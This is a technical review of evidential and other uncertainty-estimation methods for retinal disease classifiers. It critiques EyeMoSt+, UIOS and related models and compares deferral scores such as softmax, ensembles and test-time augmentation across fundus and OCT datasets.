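In the main Shantou tests, the expected calibration error of EyeMoSt+ is exactly one minus its accuracy. It is 0.171 when the accuracy is 0.829 and 0.186 when the accuracy is 0.814. This is most likely because the model was almost 100% confident in every answer, right or wrong. Most of the other models show the same pattern, so their calibration scores add little information beyond their accuracies.

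The other measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the curve's average height. If a clinic deferred images at random, the area would be about the same as the overall error rate, which is 0.171 for EyeMoSt+. A useful uncertainty score should make the area much smaller, but the published area is about 0.21. The researchers tried seven weights for the confidence penalty, and only two gave an area below the error rate, by 0.015 at most. The model made only 12 errors on the test set, so the results can't prove that the score is worse than random, but they give no sign that it would help a clinic find mistakes.

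The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high. In the experiments for choosing the loss weights, the accuracies are multiples of 1/70, which fits the test set but not the validation set of 69 pairs. The researchers therefore seem to have chosen the settings using the same eyes they used for the reported results. Accuracy ranged from 0.771 to 0.829 as they varied the weight of the fused cross-entropy loss, and they kept the setting that gave 0.829.

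### Later tests and methods

Other groups have since compared their own methods with EyeMoSt. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Modality Disentangled Representation for Ophthalmic Disease Grading and Diagnosis*, tested it on GAMMA and on three datasets from Harvard-30k, a larger public collection. Their own method, IMDR, separates the information that the two images share from the information unique to each. These are the accuracies with a ResNet-50 network:

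| Dataset | Ordinary fusion | EyeMoSt | IMDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 0.710 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Harvard-30k, AMD | 0.717 | 0.756 | 0.765 |
| Harvard-30k, diabetic retinopathy | 0.736 | 0.750 | 0.780 |
| Harvard-30k, glaucoma | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.765 |

EyeMoSt beat ordinary fusion by 15 points on GAMMA but by only one to four points on the Harvard datasets. On Harvard's glaucoma images, its AUC was lower than ordinary fusion's (0.754 against 0.794). Liu and colleagues had a reason to favour their own method, but less to favour ordinary fusion over EyeMoSt. The large gain on GAMMA may therefore be specific to that small dataset.

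Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Aligned Cross-Modal Learning with Top-K Wavelet Fusion and Dynamic Expert Routing*, compared methods for classifying images from Peking Union Medical College Hospital as healthy, dry AMD, wet AMD or PCV. EyeMoSt's accuracy was 0.853, and their own method, which has no evidential head, reached 0.881. This shows that EyeMoSt can learn from another hospital's images, but not that a model trained in Shantou would work in Beijing.

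ETSCL is closer to the original evidential approach. Yang and colleagues give the photograph, the OCT scan and a map of the blood vessels a Dirichlet head each, then combine the beliefs using Dempster's rule. For two images, the fused uncertainty is

$$u_F = \frac{u_1 u_2}{1 - K'}$$

where *K′* measures the conflict between them, found by multiplying each belief from one image by the beliefs in different classes from the other. Suppose the photograph gives AMD a belief of 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.3, and the OCT scan gives PCV a belief of 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.2. The conflict is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the fused uncertainty is 0.06/0.44, or 0.14. The images support different diagnoses, but the uncertainty is lower than for either one alone.

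Under Dempster's rule, the fused uncertainty can't exceed the lower of the two inputs, even when the images disagree. EyeMoSt+ errs in the other direction because it averages the two variances even when the images agree. A clinic using either method would need a separate check for disagreement, such as deferring any eye whose two images lead to different diagnoses.

ETSCL classified 84 of 100 GAMMA test pairs correctly, three more than the same model did with softmax instead of the evidential classifier. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the private data to test how well the method generalises.

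Newer work on missing images has moved away from evidential methods. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Incomplete-Modality Alignment for Ophthalmic Disease Grading and Diagnosis*, train a model to match the features of photographs and OCT scans that show the same disease, and the model can use these matches when one image is missing. On the Harvard datasets, its average accuracy without OCT scans was 78.1%, compared with 73.4% for a network trained only on photographs. EyeMoSt+ did worse than the photograph-only network in the equivalent Shantou test. But Yu and colleagues' model doesn't produce an uncertainty score, and they tested it only on held-out images from the datasets used for training.

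*RiVaT-Fuse* (2026) weights retinal photographs and patient data, such as age, by the estimated reliability of each. It keeps training and test patients separate, but it too uses a single existing dataset.

None of the evidential studies here tested a trained model on paired photographs and OCT scans from a hospital that had supplied no training images. *Diagnostic performance and generalizability of deep learning for multiple retinal diseases* reports such a test for a model without evidential uncertainty. The model, which combined photographs and OCT scans, had an AUC of 0.978 on one external set and 0.959 on another, taken with a Zeiss camera and a Svision scanner. On the second set, the AUC was 0.907 for photographs alone and 0.941 for OCT alone, and the combined model's advantage over OCT alone was not statistically significant. Testing an evidential model on such pairs would show whether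 its uncertainty rises when both devices are unfamiliar, and whether the eyes it flags are the ones it gets wrong.

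## Whether the evidential score measures what the model does not know

Evidential classifiers are useful partly because *u* is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. If it does, *u* should fall as a model trains on more images of the same kind and be high for images unlike those it trained on. Several theoretical papers argue that the usual training losses do not guarantee either behavior.

### Evidence is not a count of examples

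In the formulas, evidence acts as a count of observations, but training does not reward a network for matching it to the number of similar images it has seen. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, illustrate the problem with a coin that lands heads in seven of ten tosses. A model that outputs evidence of 7 for heads and 3 for tails has an average expected cross-entropy of 0.655. Evidence of 70 and 30 lowers this to 0.616, and evidence of 700 and 300 lowers it to 0.611, although there were still only ten tosses. Without a penalty, the loss is lowest when the model is completely certain that the probability of heads is 0.7.

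The same happens when all similar images have the same label, so the final amount of evidence depends partly on when training stops. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) trained 40 small networks on the same 1,000 examples. With no penalty, the average evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

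A penalty on evidence can stop this growth, but then the penalty's weight determines the uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a sufficiently flexible network would learn from several common losses that penalise all evidence. If the penalty has weight λ, total evidence on familiar images settles at 1/λ, so

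$$u = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

For nine classes, *u* is 0.47 if λ is 0.1 and 0.08 if λ is 0.01. The formula does not include the number of training images. When Shen and colleagues trained real networks on increasingly large samples, accuracy rose but epistemic uncertainty barely changed.

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) derived the same formula in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* and explained why it ignores sample size. They proved that this kind of training is equivalent to a statistical model in which every image has its own class probabilities. Each image's label is then the only observation of that image's probabilities, so a thousand similar images don't add up to a thousand observations of the same probabilities.

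The formula does not apply directly to UIOS, because UIOS uses Sensoy and colleagues' penalty, which covers only evidence for wrong classes. With that penalty, *u* depends heavily on whether labels agree. Suppose half of a group of identical-looking eyes are labelled "glaucoma" and half "healthy". For a two-class model trained with the expected cross-entropy and the penalty at full weight, the average loss is lowest when the evidence for each class is about 0.34. This gives a *u* of about 0.75, whether the group contains 20 eyes or 20,000. The model would have learned all it could about these eyes, so its high *u* would reflect aleatoric uncertainty.

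Bengs and colleagues also tried to prove that a penalty can't solve the problem if its weight, λ, is too high or too low. Shen and colleagues point out that those proofs treat the entropy of a completely certain distribution as zero, when it is minus infinity. The simulations are still informative. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the uncertainty ranged from 0 to 9.96, out of a maximum of 9.97, depending only on λ.

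With the larger weights, uncertainty fell as the number of tosses increased. But 100 tosses with a weight of 0.1 gave the same result as 10,000 tosses with a weight of 10, so the researchers probably applied the penalty once to the whole dataset. Evidential classifiers normally apply it to every image, which cancels the benefit of more data.

Jürgens and colleagues propose a standard for judging epistemic uncertainty: how much predictions vary when an ordinary model is trained on each of many new training sets of the same size. They repeated the sampling and training 100 times on artificial data with known probabilities. Without a penalty, the evidential model's range of plausible probabilities was far too narrow. Adding a penalty widened the range, but it still differed substantially from the standard, especially where there was no training data. Changing the penalty's weight did not fix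 this.

### Ranking images without a meaningful scale

To choose which photographs a doctor should check, a clinic may only need doubtful images to have a higher *u* than others, even if *u* has no precise meaning. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is why evidential models often detect OOD images well. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also notes that measures such as AUC often depend only on the order of the scores. Wang and colleagues chose the UIOS threshold from the model's errors on validation images, so they did not have to assume that a *u* of 0.1158 had a particular meaning.

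Shen and colleagues accept that evidential models can be useful OOD detectors. In their tests on everyday photographs, the models detected OOD images best with the smallest penalty weight, 0.0001, which sets a target of 10,000 units of evidence for every familiar image. The target is meaningless as a count, but it is high enough to leave plenty of room for unfamiliar images to score lower.

This defence has practical limits. Retraining a model can change the scale of *u*, so a clinic would have to choose a new threshold after every update. Training can also fail in a way that makes *u* useless. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2026) describes a model with many classes and little training data that learned to keep increasing its evidence for every class equally. Its accuracy fell to chance, while the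 rising total evidence would have pushed *u* towards zero. Phasing in the penalty more gradually prevented this.

The evidential score may also rank cases poorly. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compared how well 19 methods ranked cases by epistemic uncertainty, on simulated data where the correct ranking was known. The evidential network was one of the two worst methods under all three ways of generating the data. The best were Gaussian processes and a related neural network, which account for how far a case is from the training data. The scale of the evidential scores can't explain the result, because the comparison used only their order. However, the result may not carry over to large image networks.

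Some researchers accept the criticism but still use evidential training. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on ranked results, treats evidential training as a heuristic. It relies on a penalty and early stopping to keep the model's distributions from collapsing to a single point.

### Learning uncertainty from several networks

Another response is to fit the Dirichlet distribution to the measured disagreement among several networks trained on the same task. If the networks disagree about an image, the training data probably does not determine the answer.

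Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki train several ordinary softmax classifiers from different random starting points and fit a Dirichlet distribution to their predictions for each image. With two classes, if the disease probabilities have mean *m* and variance *v*, the total strength is

$$S = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1$$

Suppose five networks give disease probabilities of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The mean is 0.80 and the variance is 0.005, so *S* is 31 and *u* is 0.06. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00, the mean is the same but *S* falls to 7 and *u* rises to 0.29. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report that, after setting aside the most uncertain images, their method was at least as accurate on the rest as evidential models were.

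A clinic using this method has to run every network on every image. Shen and colleagues avoid this by training several networks on different random subsets of the data, then training a single network to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches their predictions. Developers still have to train all the networks, but the clinic runs only one. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their method was among the best at detecting both OOD images and errors. Its epistemic uncertainty also fell as the training set grew, as it should.

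If networks trained on the same hospital's images all learn the same shortcut, such as relying on a camera's notch, they may all give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

A second objection is that the usual loss includes only training images, so it does not directly control how much evidence a model produces for other images. UIOS flagged most photographs of diseases it had not been trained on, which suggests that unfamiliar images often get little evidence, even though the loss does not require this.

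The final layer computes evidence from the image's features, so an unfamiliar photograph can get a lower uncertainty score than a real case if it has more of a feature that the model learned to count as evidence. Suppose a two-class model has learned a feature that responds to small dark spots, and each unit of it adds 10 to the evidence for retinopathy. A typical diseased eye has a value of 5, which gives evidence of 50 and a *u* of 0.04. At another clinic, dust on the lens gives a healthy eye a value of 7, so the model computes evidence of 70 for retinopathy and a lower *u* of 0.03.

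Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, found a similar weakness using a simple two-dimensional dataset with two classes. Both a softmax model and an evidential one were uncertain mainly along the boundary between the classes. They assigned low uncertainty to points far from that boundary, even when those points were also far from all the training data.

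They then tested models on CIFAR-10 photographs with added faults such as noise and blur. The table shows how well each model's confidence separated these photographs from clean ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) multiplied by 100, where higher is better. DAEDL is Yoon and Kim's method.

| Model | Mildest faults | Most severe faults |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 56.4 | 75.0 |
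| Standard evidential model | 54.8 | 70.2 |
| DAEDL | 57.9 | 77.7 |

The standard evidential model did worse than softmax at every level of severity, although it did better on altered handwritten digits (82.8 against 78.5). A fault in a photograph is a smaller change than a switch to a completely different kind of image, so it is closer to the change a new camera would cause. The OCT-trained UIOS had a similar problem with RETOUCH scans.

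These scores came from each model's top probability, not from *u*, but in Yoon and Kim's other tests the two worked almost equally well for the standard evidential model. Its AUPR for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from street-view house numbers was 78.9 with the top probability and 79.1 with total evidence.

### Adding the density of the features

DAEDL tries to solve the problem by checking whether an image's features are common in the training data. After training the network, Yoon and Kim fit a normal distribution to the features of each class. They use these distributions to estimate how densely the training images cluster around a new image's features, and convert the estimate to a number *s* between 0 and 1. The Dirichlet values are then

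$$\alpha_k = \exp(s\,z_k)$$

The table applies this to a three-class image with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0.

| Density score *s* | Total strength | Top probability | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (typical training image) | 58.3 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 0 (no similar training images) | 3.0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The classifier's raw scores are the same in every row, but its confidence disappears as the image becomes less typical. The formula works as intended only if the raw scores are high enough. If they are all negative, lowering *s* increases the total strength and reduces *u*.

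Carlotti and colleagues use density to make evidence behave like a count again. Their method, DIP-EDL, multiplies the number of training images by the estimated density around the new image, then divides the result among the classes in proportion to an ordinary classifier's probabilities. If the effective number of similar training images is 50 and the disease probability is 0.9, the evidence is 45 for disease and 5 for no disease, and *u* is 0.04. If the effective number is 0.2 and the probability is the same, the evidence is 0.18 for disease and 0.02 for no disease, and *u* is 0.91.

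They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 and photos of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. They also trained models to tell galaxies from quasars by their light spectra, using stars as the unfamiliar class. The table shows the AUC for separating unfamiliar examples from familiar ones. A deep ensemble combines several separately trained networks.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Stars |
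|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential model | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.493 |
| DAEDL | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.575 |
| DIP-EDL | 0.900 | 0.966 | 0.679 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.907 | 0.963 | 0.743 |

DIP-EDL did much better than the standard evidential model, but the comparison may overstate its advantage because the standard model was a weak and unusually unstable baseline. The standard model classified only 75% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95% for DIP-EDL. The deep ensemble did better than DIP-EDL on the two harder tests.

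Nearly all of DIP-EDL's ability to detect unfamiliar images came from the density estimate. When Carlotti and colleagues removed it, the AUC on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.504, no better than guessing. The AUC remained at 0.900 when they removed the classifier instead. A clinic might therefore get much the same warning by adding a density estimate to an ordinary softmax model.

Density is hard to estimate when an image has hundreds of features. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls direct density estimates unreliable for DINOv2 features and measures the angle to the nearest class average instead. Its evidential model became less confident as features grew less familiar, but its task was to find unfamiliar objects within a scene, not to screen for eye disease. Shen and colleagues found that two earlier density-based methods had no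 clear advantage over simpler evidential models.

Even a perfect density estimate can't detect an unfamiliar image if the network gives it the same features as a familiar one. Yoon and Kim try to prevent this by limiting how much each layer can stretch differences between images. Their proof that uncertainty rises with distance from the training images also requires residual connections, which carry information past some layers. The method may therefore suit ResNet-50, the network in UIOS, better than VGG-16, which they used for CIFAR-10 and which has no residual connections. But neither Yoon and Kim nor Carlotti and colleagues report tests on retinal images.

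### Two kinds of uncertainty from one prediction

The third objection applies to models like EyeMoSt+, which output a normal-inverse-gamma distribution and compute aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from it. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which introduced this approach for predicting quantities, presents it as a way to learn both kinds at once. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2022) that the data can't determine how much of each there is.

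The model has four outputs, but the Student's t distribution it uses to predict a label has only three parameters: its centre γ, its degrees of freedom 2α and its scale β(1 + δ)/(δα). Different values of δ and β can give the same scale, for example when α is fixed at 2.

| δ | β | Scale | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
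| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Each possible label has the same probability in all three rows, so no amount of data could show which row is right. A clinic reading the first row might conclude that more training data would remove most of the uncertainty, while the last row suggests that most of it is permanent.

The penalty in the original method doesn't solve this. It shrinks as δ falls, so a model can always reduce its loss by lowering δ towards zero and adjusting β to keep the same scale. In the limit, the model would label all the uncertainty epistemic, whatever the data. EyeMoSt+ uses a different extra loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by α + δ + 1/β. For the distribution in the table, that sum is smallest when δ is about 0.71. The loss therefore favours a particular split because of its formula, not because of evidence in the eye data.

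Meinert and colleagues tested the original method on points scattered around a curve, with noise that had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty never rose much above 0.7, yet the epistemic uncertainty was high outside the range of the training data, as it should be. They traced this to training, during which large early errors push δ down, so regions that the network is slow to fit end up with more epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that the method is a heuristic, but still valuable if the response to high uncertainty is to ask a person.

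EyeMoSt+ largely avoids the objection when it combines a photograph with an OCT scan, because it uses only the degrees of freedom and the scale, which are the same in every row of the table. But the degrees of freedom (2α), which EyeMoSt+ uses to decide how much each image counts, may be unreliable for another reason. In Meinert and colleagues' experiment, α settled at about 2, although it should have been very large for normally distributed noise.

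### Conditional entropy for glaucoma detection

Tan and Wang (2026), in *Evidential Deep Learning with conditional entropy for glaucoma detection*, keep the evidential classifier but replace *u*. They argue that *u* has no conventional justification in information theory. Their alternative averages entropy over every probability in the Dirichlet distribution. For a two-class model with values α and β, the result is

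$$H = \psi(\alpha+\beta+1) - \frac{\alpha\,\psi(\alpha+1) + \beta\,\psi(\beta+1)}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where ψ is the digamma function. This conditional entropy behaves very differently from *u*:

| Evidence for glaucoma | Evidence for healthy | *u* | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 45 | 45 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

Conditional entropy detects conflicting evidence, which *u* misses, but it is lower for an image with no evidence than for one with strong evidence on both sides. Tan and Wang leave open whether it measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Shen and colleagues list it as the usual evidential measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and the table supports that interpretation.

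Tan and Wang also replaced the usual penalty with one that rewards high conditional entropy on wrong answers. They trained one set of models on whole fundus photographs from a balanced subset of AIROGS, and another on RIM-ONE, a Spanish dataset of photographs cropped around the optic disc. They then measured how well each uncertainty score separated the original test images from unfamiliar ones, which came from CRFO (79 whole photographs) for the AIROGS models and ACRIMA (705 cropped photographs) for the RIM-ONE models. The calibration errors below are for the original test images, sorted into bins of equal size.

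| Model | Calibration error, AIROGS | AUC, CRFO | Calibration error, RIM-ONE | AUC, ACRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.054 | 0.82 | 0.048 | 0.60 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.025 | 0.81 | 0.027 | 0.70 |
| Evidential, *u* | 0.025 | 0.75 | 0.032 | 0.69 |
| Evidential, conditional entropy | 0.019 | 0.87 | 0.021 | 0.70 |

Conditional entropy was clearly better than *u* at detecting CRFO images, but on ACRIMA the two were almost equal. The ordinary classifier also beat *u* on CRFO, so evidential training with the standard score made detection worse there. Because Tan and Wang changed both the score and the training penalty, the results don't show which change helped. They could find out by computing both scores from the same trained model.

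The calibration results favour the new method on both datasets, but RIM-ONE has only 146 test images, and Tan and Wang used half of them to choose the training settings. With so few images, a difference between 0.021 and 0.027 is too small to mean much. Calibration error measures the model's probabilities, not its uncertainty score. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki's failed model had a low calibration error because it was unconfident and usually wrong. Tan and Wang's models were about 90% accurate, so they did not fail in this way.

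A high uncertainty score may show that a photograph came from CRFO without showing that the diagnosis is wrong. Tan and Wang found that wrong answers on the original test images tended to have higher uncertainty, but don't report whether this was also true on CRFO or ACRIMA.

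## How other warning signals compare

An evidential classifier is worth adopting only if *u* gives better warnings than the scores a clinic could get from an ordinary model. Researchers have tested several of these simpler scores on retinal images, and some need no extra training.

### How the rival scores work

The simplest score is the top softmax probability, and a clinic defers the images where it is lowest. This requires no computation beyond the ordinary prediction, but softmax is overconfident on unfamiliar images.

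Entropy also comes from the ordinary prediction, but it uses the probabilities of all the classes:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Two images with the same top probability can have different entropy. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95. With only two classes, entropy and the top probability always rank images in the same order of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues argue that entropy may miss OOD images because it reflects uncertainty only among the known classes.

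Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training and runs the network on the same image several times. If the predictions vary a lot, the result is uncertain. Developers train only one network, but a clinic has to run it repeatedly on each image (between 5 and 50 times in the studies below).

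A deep ensemble measures disagreement among separately trained networks. Suppose two networks estimate the probability of disease in one eye as 0.9 and 0.1, and both estimate it as 0.5 in another eye. The average is 0.5 for each eye, so the entropy of the average is equally high, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for the first eye and zero for the second. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one. In the 2023 tests by Zou and colleagues, a deep ensemble took 8.28 seconds to run, compared with 3.22 seconds for EyeMoSt.

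Test-time augmentation runs one network on several altered copies of an image, such as rotated or brightened ones, and measures how much the predictions vary. It needs no extra training, but the network must run once for each copy.

Distance scores use the features a network computes just before its final layer. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between an image's features and the nearest class average. If that average is (1, 0), an image with features (3, 1) has a distance of 0.05, and one with features (1, 1) has a distance of 0.29. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how widely the training images' features vary. Both distances need only one run of the network, but a clinic that buys a finished product may have no access to the network's features.

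Training with sample outliers, also called outlier exposure, adds foreign images to the training set. Developers can train the model to assign every class equal probability on these images, or put them in an extra "reject" class and use its probability as the warning score. The model takes little compute to run, but developers have to guess what kinds of foreign images a clinic will encounter.

### Risk-coverage curves

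Suppose a model misdiagnoses three of ten images, and two scores each rank the images from most to least certain. Score A ranks the errors seventh, ninth and tenth, while Score B ranks them second, sixth and tenth. The table shows how many accepted answers are wrong as the clinic defers more images.

| Images accepted | Errors with score A | Errors with score B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 (30%) | 3 (30%) |
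| 8 | 1 (13%) | 2 (25%) |
| 6 | 0 | 2 (33%) |
| 4 | 0 | 1 (25%) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 (50%) |

The risk-coverage curve plots these error rates. The area under it is 0.08 for score A and 0.27 for score B, and would average 0.30 for random deferral. With score B, deferring two images lowers the error rate, but deferring four raises it above the rate with no deferral.

Even a perfect score, which put all three errors last, would have an area of 0.06, because the area also reflects the model's accuracy.

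### Finding errors is different from recognising foreign images

Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 photographs from a new camera. A score that flagged all 100 would recognise the new camera every time, but a doctor would have to check nine correct answers for every wrong one. The ideal score for the clinic would flag only the ten errors, even though it would miss 90% of the unfamiliar photographs.

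The two tasks are the same when the patient has a disease outside the model's categories, because any diagnosis the model gives is wrong. It is harder to tell whether they are the same for ungradable photographs, because nobody can confirm the right diagnosis from the photograph. Researchers therefore usually test only whether a score flags these photographs as ungradable.

### Finding errors on another country's photographs

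Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested whether deferral still works when the patients and cameras change. They trained models to detect referable retinopathy on 35,126 American photographs from EyePACS, then tested them on 42,670 other EyePACS photographs and 2,929 from the Indian APTOS dataset. They compared 12 methods, none of them evidential, and deferred the images with the highest entropy.

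The table shows accuracy on the accepted images for four of the methods. The last one, mean-field variational inference, learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's weights and samples from those ranges to make several predictions.

| Method | EyePACS, none deferred | EyePACS, 50% deferred | EyePACS, 70% deferred | APTOS, none deferred | APTOS, 50% deferred | APTOS, 70% deferred |
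|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

On EyePACS, deferring half of the photographs to a doctor cut the ordinary network's error rate from 11.4% to 4.1%. On APTOS, deferring half cut the rate only from 13.8% to 12.4%, and deferring 70% raised it to 14.6% on the photographs that remained. Variational inference was the least accurate of the four methods on EyePACS, but its uncertainty was far more useful on APTOS.

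The usual AUC did not reveal the problem, because the ordinary network scored higher on APTOS (0.922) than on EyePACS (0.874). Among accepted APTOS images, however, its AUC fell to 0.801 with half the images deferred and 0.554 with 70% deferred. Band and colleagues conclude that most methods' uncertainty was no better than random deferral on APTOS. That seems too harsh on the deep ensemble, whose accuracy rose by five points when half the images were deferred. AUC can fall while accuracy rises if nearly all the accepted answers are "no referable disease" and the few diseased eyes among them score as low as the rest. This would still be worrying, since the remaining errors would be missed disease.

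Deferral worked better when the test eyes had more severe disease than the training eyes. Band and colleagues trained the models on eyes with retinopathy no worse than moderate and tested them on 3,524 severe or proliferative cases. Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy after deferring about half of the cases, while the ordinary network had to defer nearly 20 percentage points more. Variational inference, which had done very well on the Indian photographs, was one of three methods that often missed severe disease while assigning low uncertainty to the result.

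A newer foundation model did not prevent such failures. Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, kept RETFound's weights fixed and trained several kinds of final layer on APTOS. The most sensitive layer was a simplified version of SNGP, a method designed to give less certain predictions for features far from the training data. It missed 3 of the 154 referable cases among 366 photographs. With the 73 highest-entropy photographs deferred, it missed none among the rest.

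A lower referral threshold could have worked almost as well as deferral. The published figures imply that deferral would produce 143 automatic referrals and 73 photographs for a person to check, or 216 patients in all. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 also missed no cases and would have referred 221 patients. Deferral still has an advantage, because checking a photograph costs less than a specialist appointment. The results may be optimistic, since they come from validation images that Mardhani probably also used to select the model version.

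The same model missed 616 of 844 referable cases on DDR, another retinopathy dataset. Deferring the most uncertain 20% of photographs left 519 missed cases. Random deferral would have left about 493, so the uncertainty score was slightly worse than chance at finding missed disease. A Bayesian final layer trained on DDR itself did better. Deferral reduced its missed cases from 129 to 72, compared with about 103 for random deferral.

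Part of the failure may be specific to this final layer. Its AUC on DDR was 0.583, whereas Hou and colleagues' fine-tuned RETFound models did much better when moved from APTOS to other datasets. Mardhani did not test an evidential layer. The study also did not report deferral results for plain softmax, so it can't show whether the more complex scores were better.

### Finding errors across three diseases

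In November 2026, Jebeli and colleagues published a much larger comparison, with more than 242,000 fundus photographs from 32 datasets. They tested DINOv2, DINOv2 with focal loss (which gives difficult training images more weight) and RETFound-Green (an eye-specific foundation model) on retinopathy, AMD and glaucoma. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve for each disease and model, where lower is better.

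| Model and disease | Top softmax probability | Monte Carlo dropout | Test-time augmentation | Ensemble spread | Ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, AMD | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.052 | 0.154 | 0.142 |
| DINOv2, retinopathy | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.184 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| DINOv2, glaucoma | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.042 | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| RETFound-Green, AMD | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
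| RETFound-Green, retinopathy | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.236 | 0.194 | 0.155 |
| RETFound-Green, glaucoma | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| Focal loss, AMD | 0.122 | 0.168 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.126 |
| Focal loss, retinopathy | 0.163 | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.164 |
| Focal loss, glaucoma | 0.072 | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.171 | 0.081 |

No method was best throughout. Ensemble spread did worse than the top softmax probability in all nine disease-model pairs, which was the most consistent result. The ensemble's entropy did about as well as the top probability, so the problem was mainly using spread as the score. Spread is zero when all the members are equally unsure, as with the second eye in the earlier example.

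The ensemble in Jebeli and colleagues' study was also limited, because its members were five final layers trained on top of one fixed network and so all used the same features. Band and colleagues trained whole networks separately, and their ensemble was more accurate than the ordinary network on both datasets, with or without deferral. Jebeli and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence against full deep ensembles.

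Test-time augmentation helped most with AMD and glaucoma. For AMD with DINOv2, a clinic that wanted no more than 5% of accepted answers to be wrong could have accepted the model's answers for 57.3% of photographs using test-time augmentation, compared with 4.7% using the top probability. Some of this gain probably came from better answers rather than better warnings, because the method also averages the predictions from altered copies of each photograph.

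A model's area can also fall while the model gets worse at detecting disease. Test-time augmentation more than halved RETFound-Green's area for AMD, but it also lowered the model's AUC for detecting AMD from 0.883 to 0.810. AMD was rare in these datasets, so fewer false alarms could have lowered the overall error rate even as the model became worse at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones.

For retinopathy, no method could accept more than 6% of photographs at the same 5% error limit. But the classifiers were weak, with AUCs of about 0.8, probably in part because the researchers trained only the final layer. Band and colleagues trained every layer of their ordinary network, and its error rate stayed below 5% while it accepted half of the EyePACS photographs.

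Jebeli and colleagues did not test an evidential method or use images from an unseen site. Every test image came from a dataset that also supplied training images. Their benchmark also covers conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers instead of a warning score.

### Recognising unfamiliar eyes

Nandy and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise foreign images. Like an evidential classifier, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution, but its training included examples of outliers. The familiar training images came from the Singapore screening programme. The outliers were 25,000 everyday photographs, plus 1,200 retinal photographs from the Kaggle release of EyePACS. They set the threshold to flag 5% of the Singapore test images and compared the network with using an ordinary classifier's entropy to detect foreign images.

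| Test images | Flagged by entropy | Flagged by outlier-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| EyePACS, which also supplied outliers | 1.2% | 90.9% |
| Messidor, which supplied none | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| Mayuri, a private set that supplied none | 6.1% | 21.4% |
| Three sets of non-retinal images | 0.3% to 1.7% | 97.7% to 100% |

The network had mostly learned to recognise EyePACS photographs. It flagged only about a fifth of the photographs from the two unseen retinal sources, and photographs from a new hospital would be more like those.

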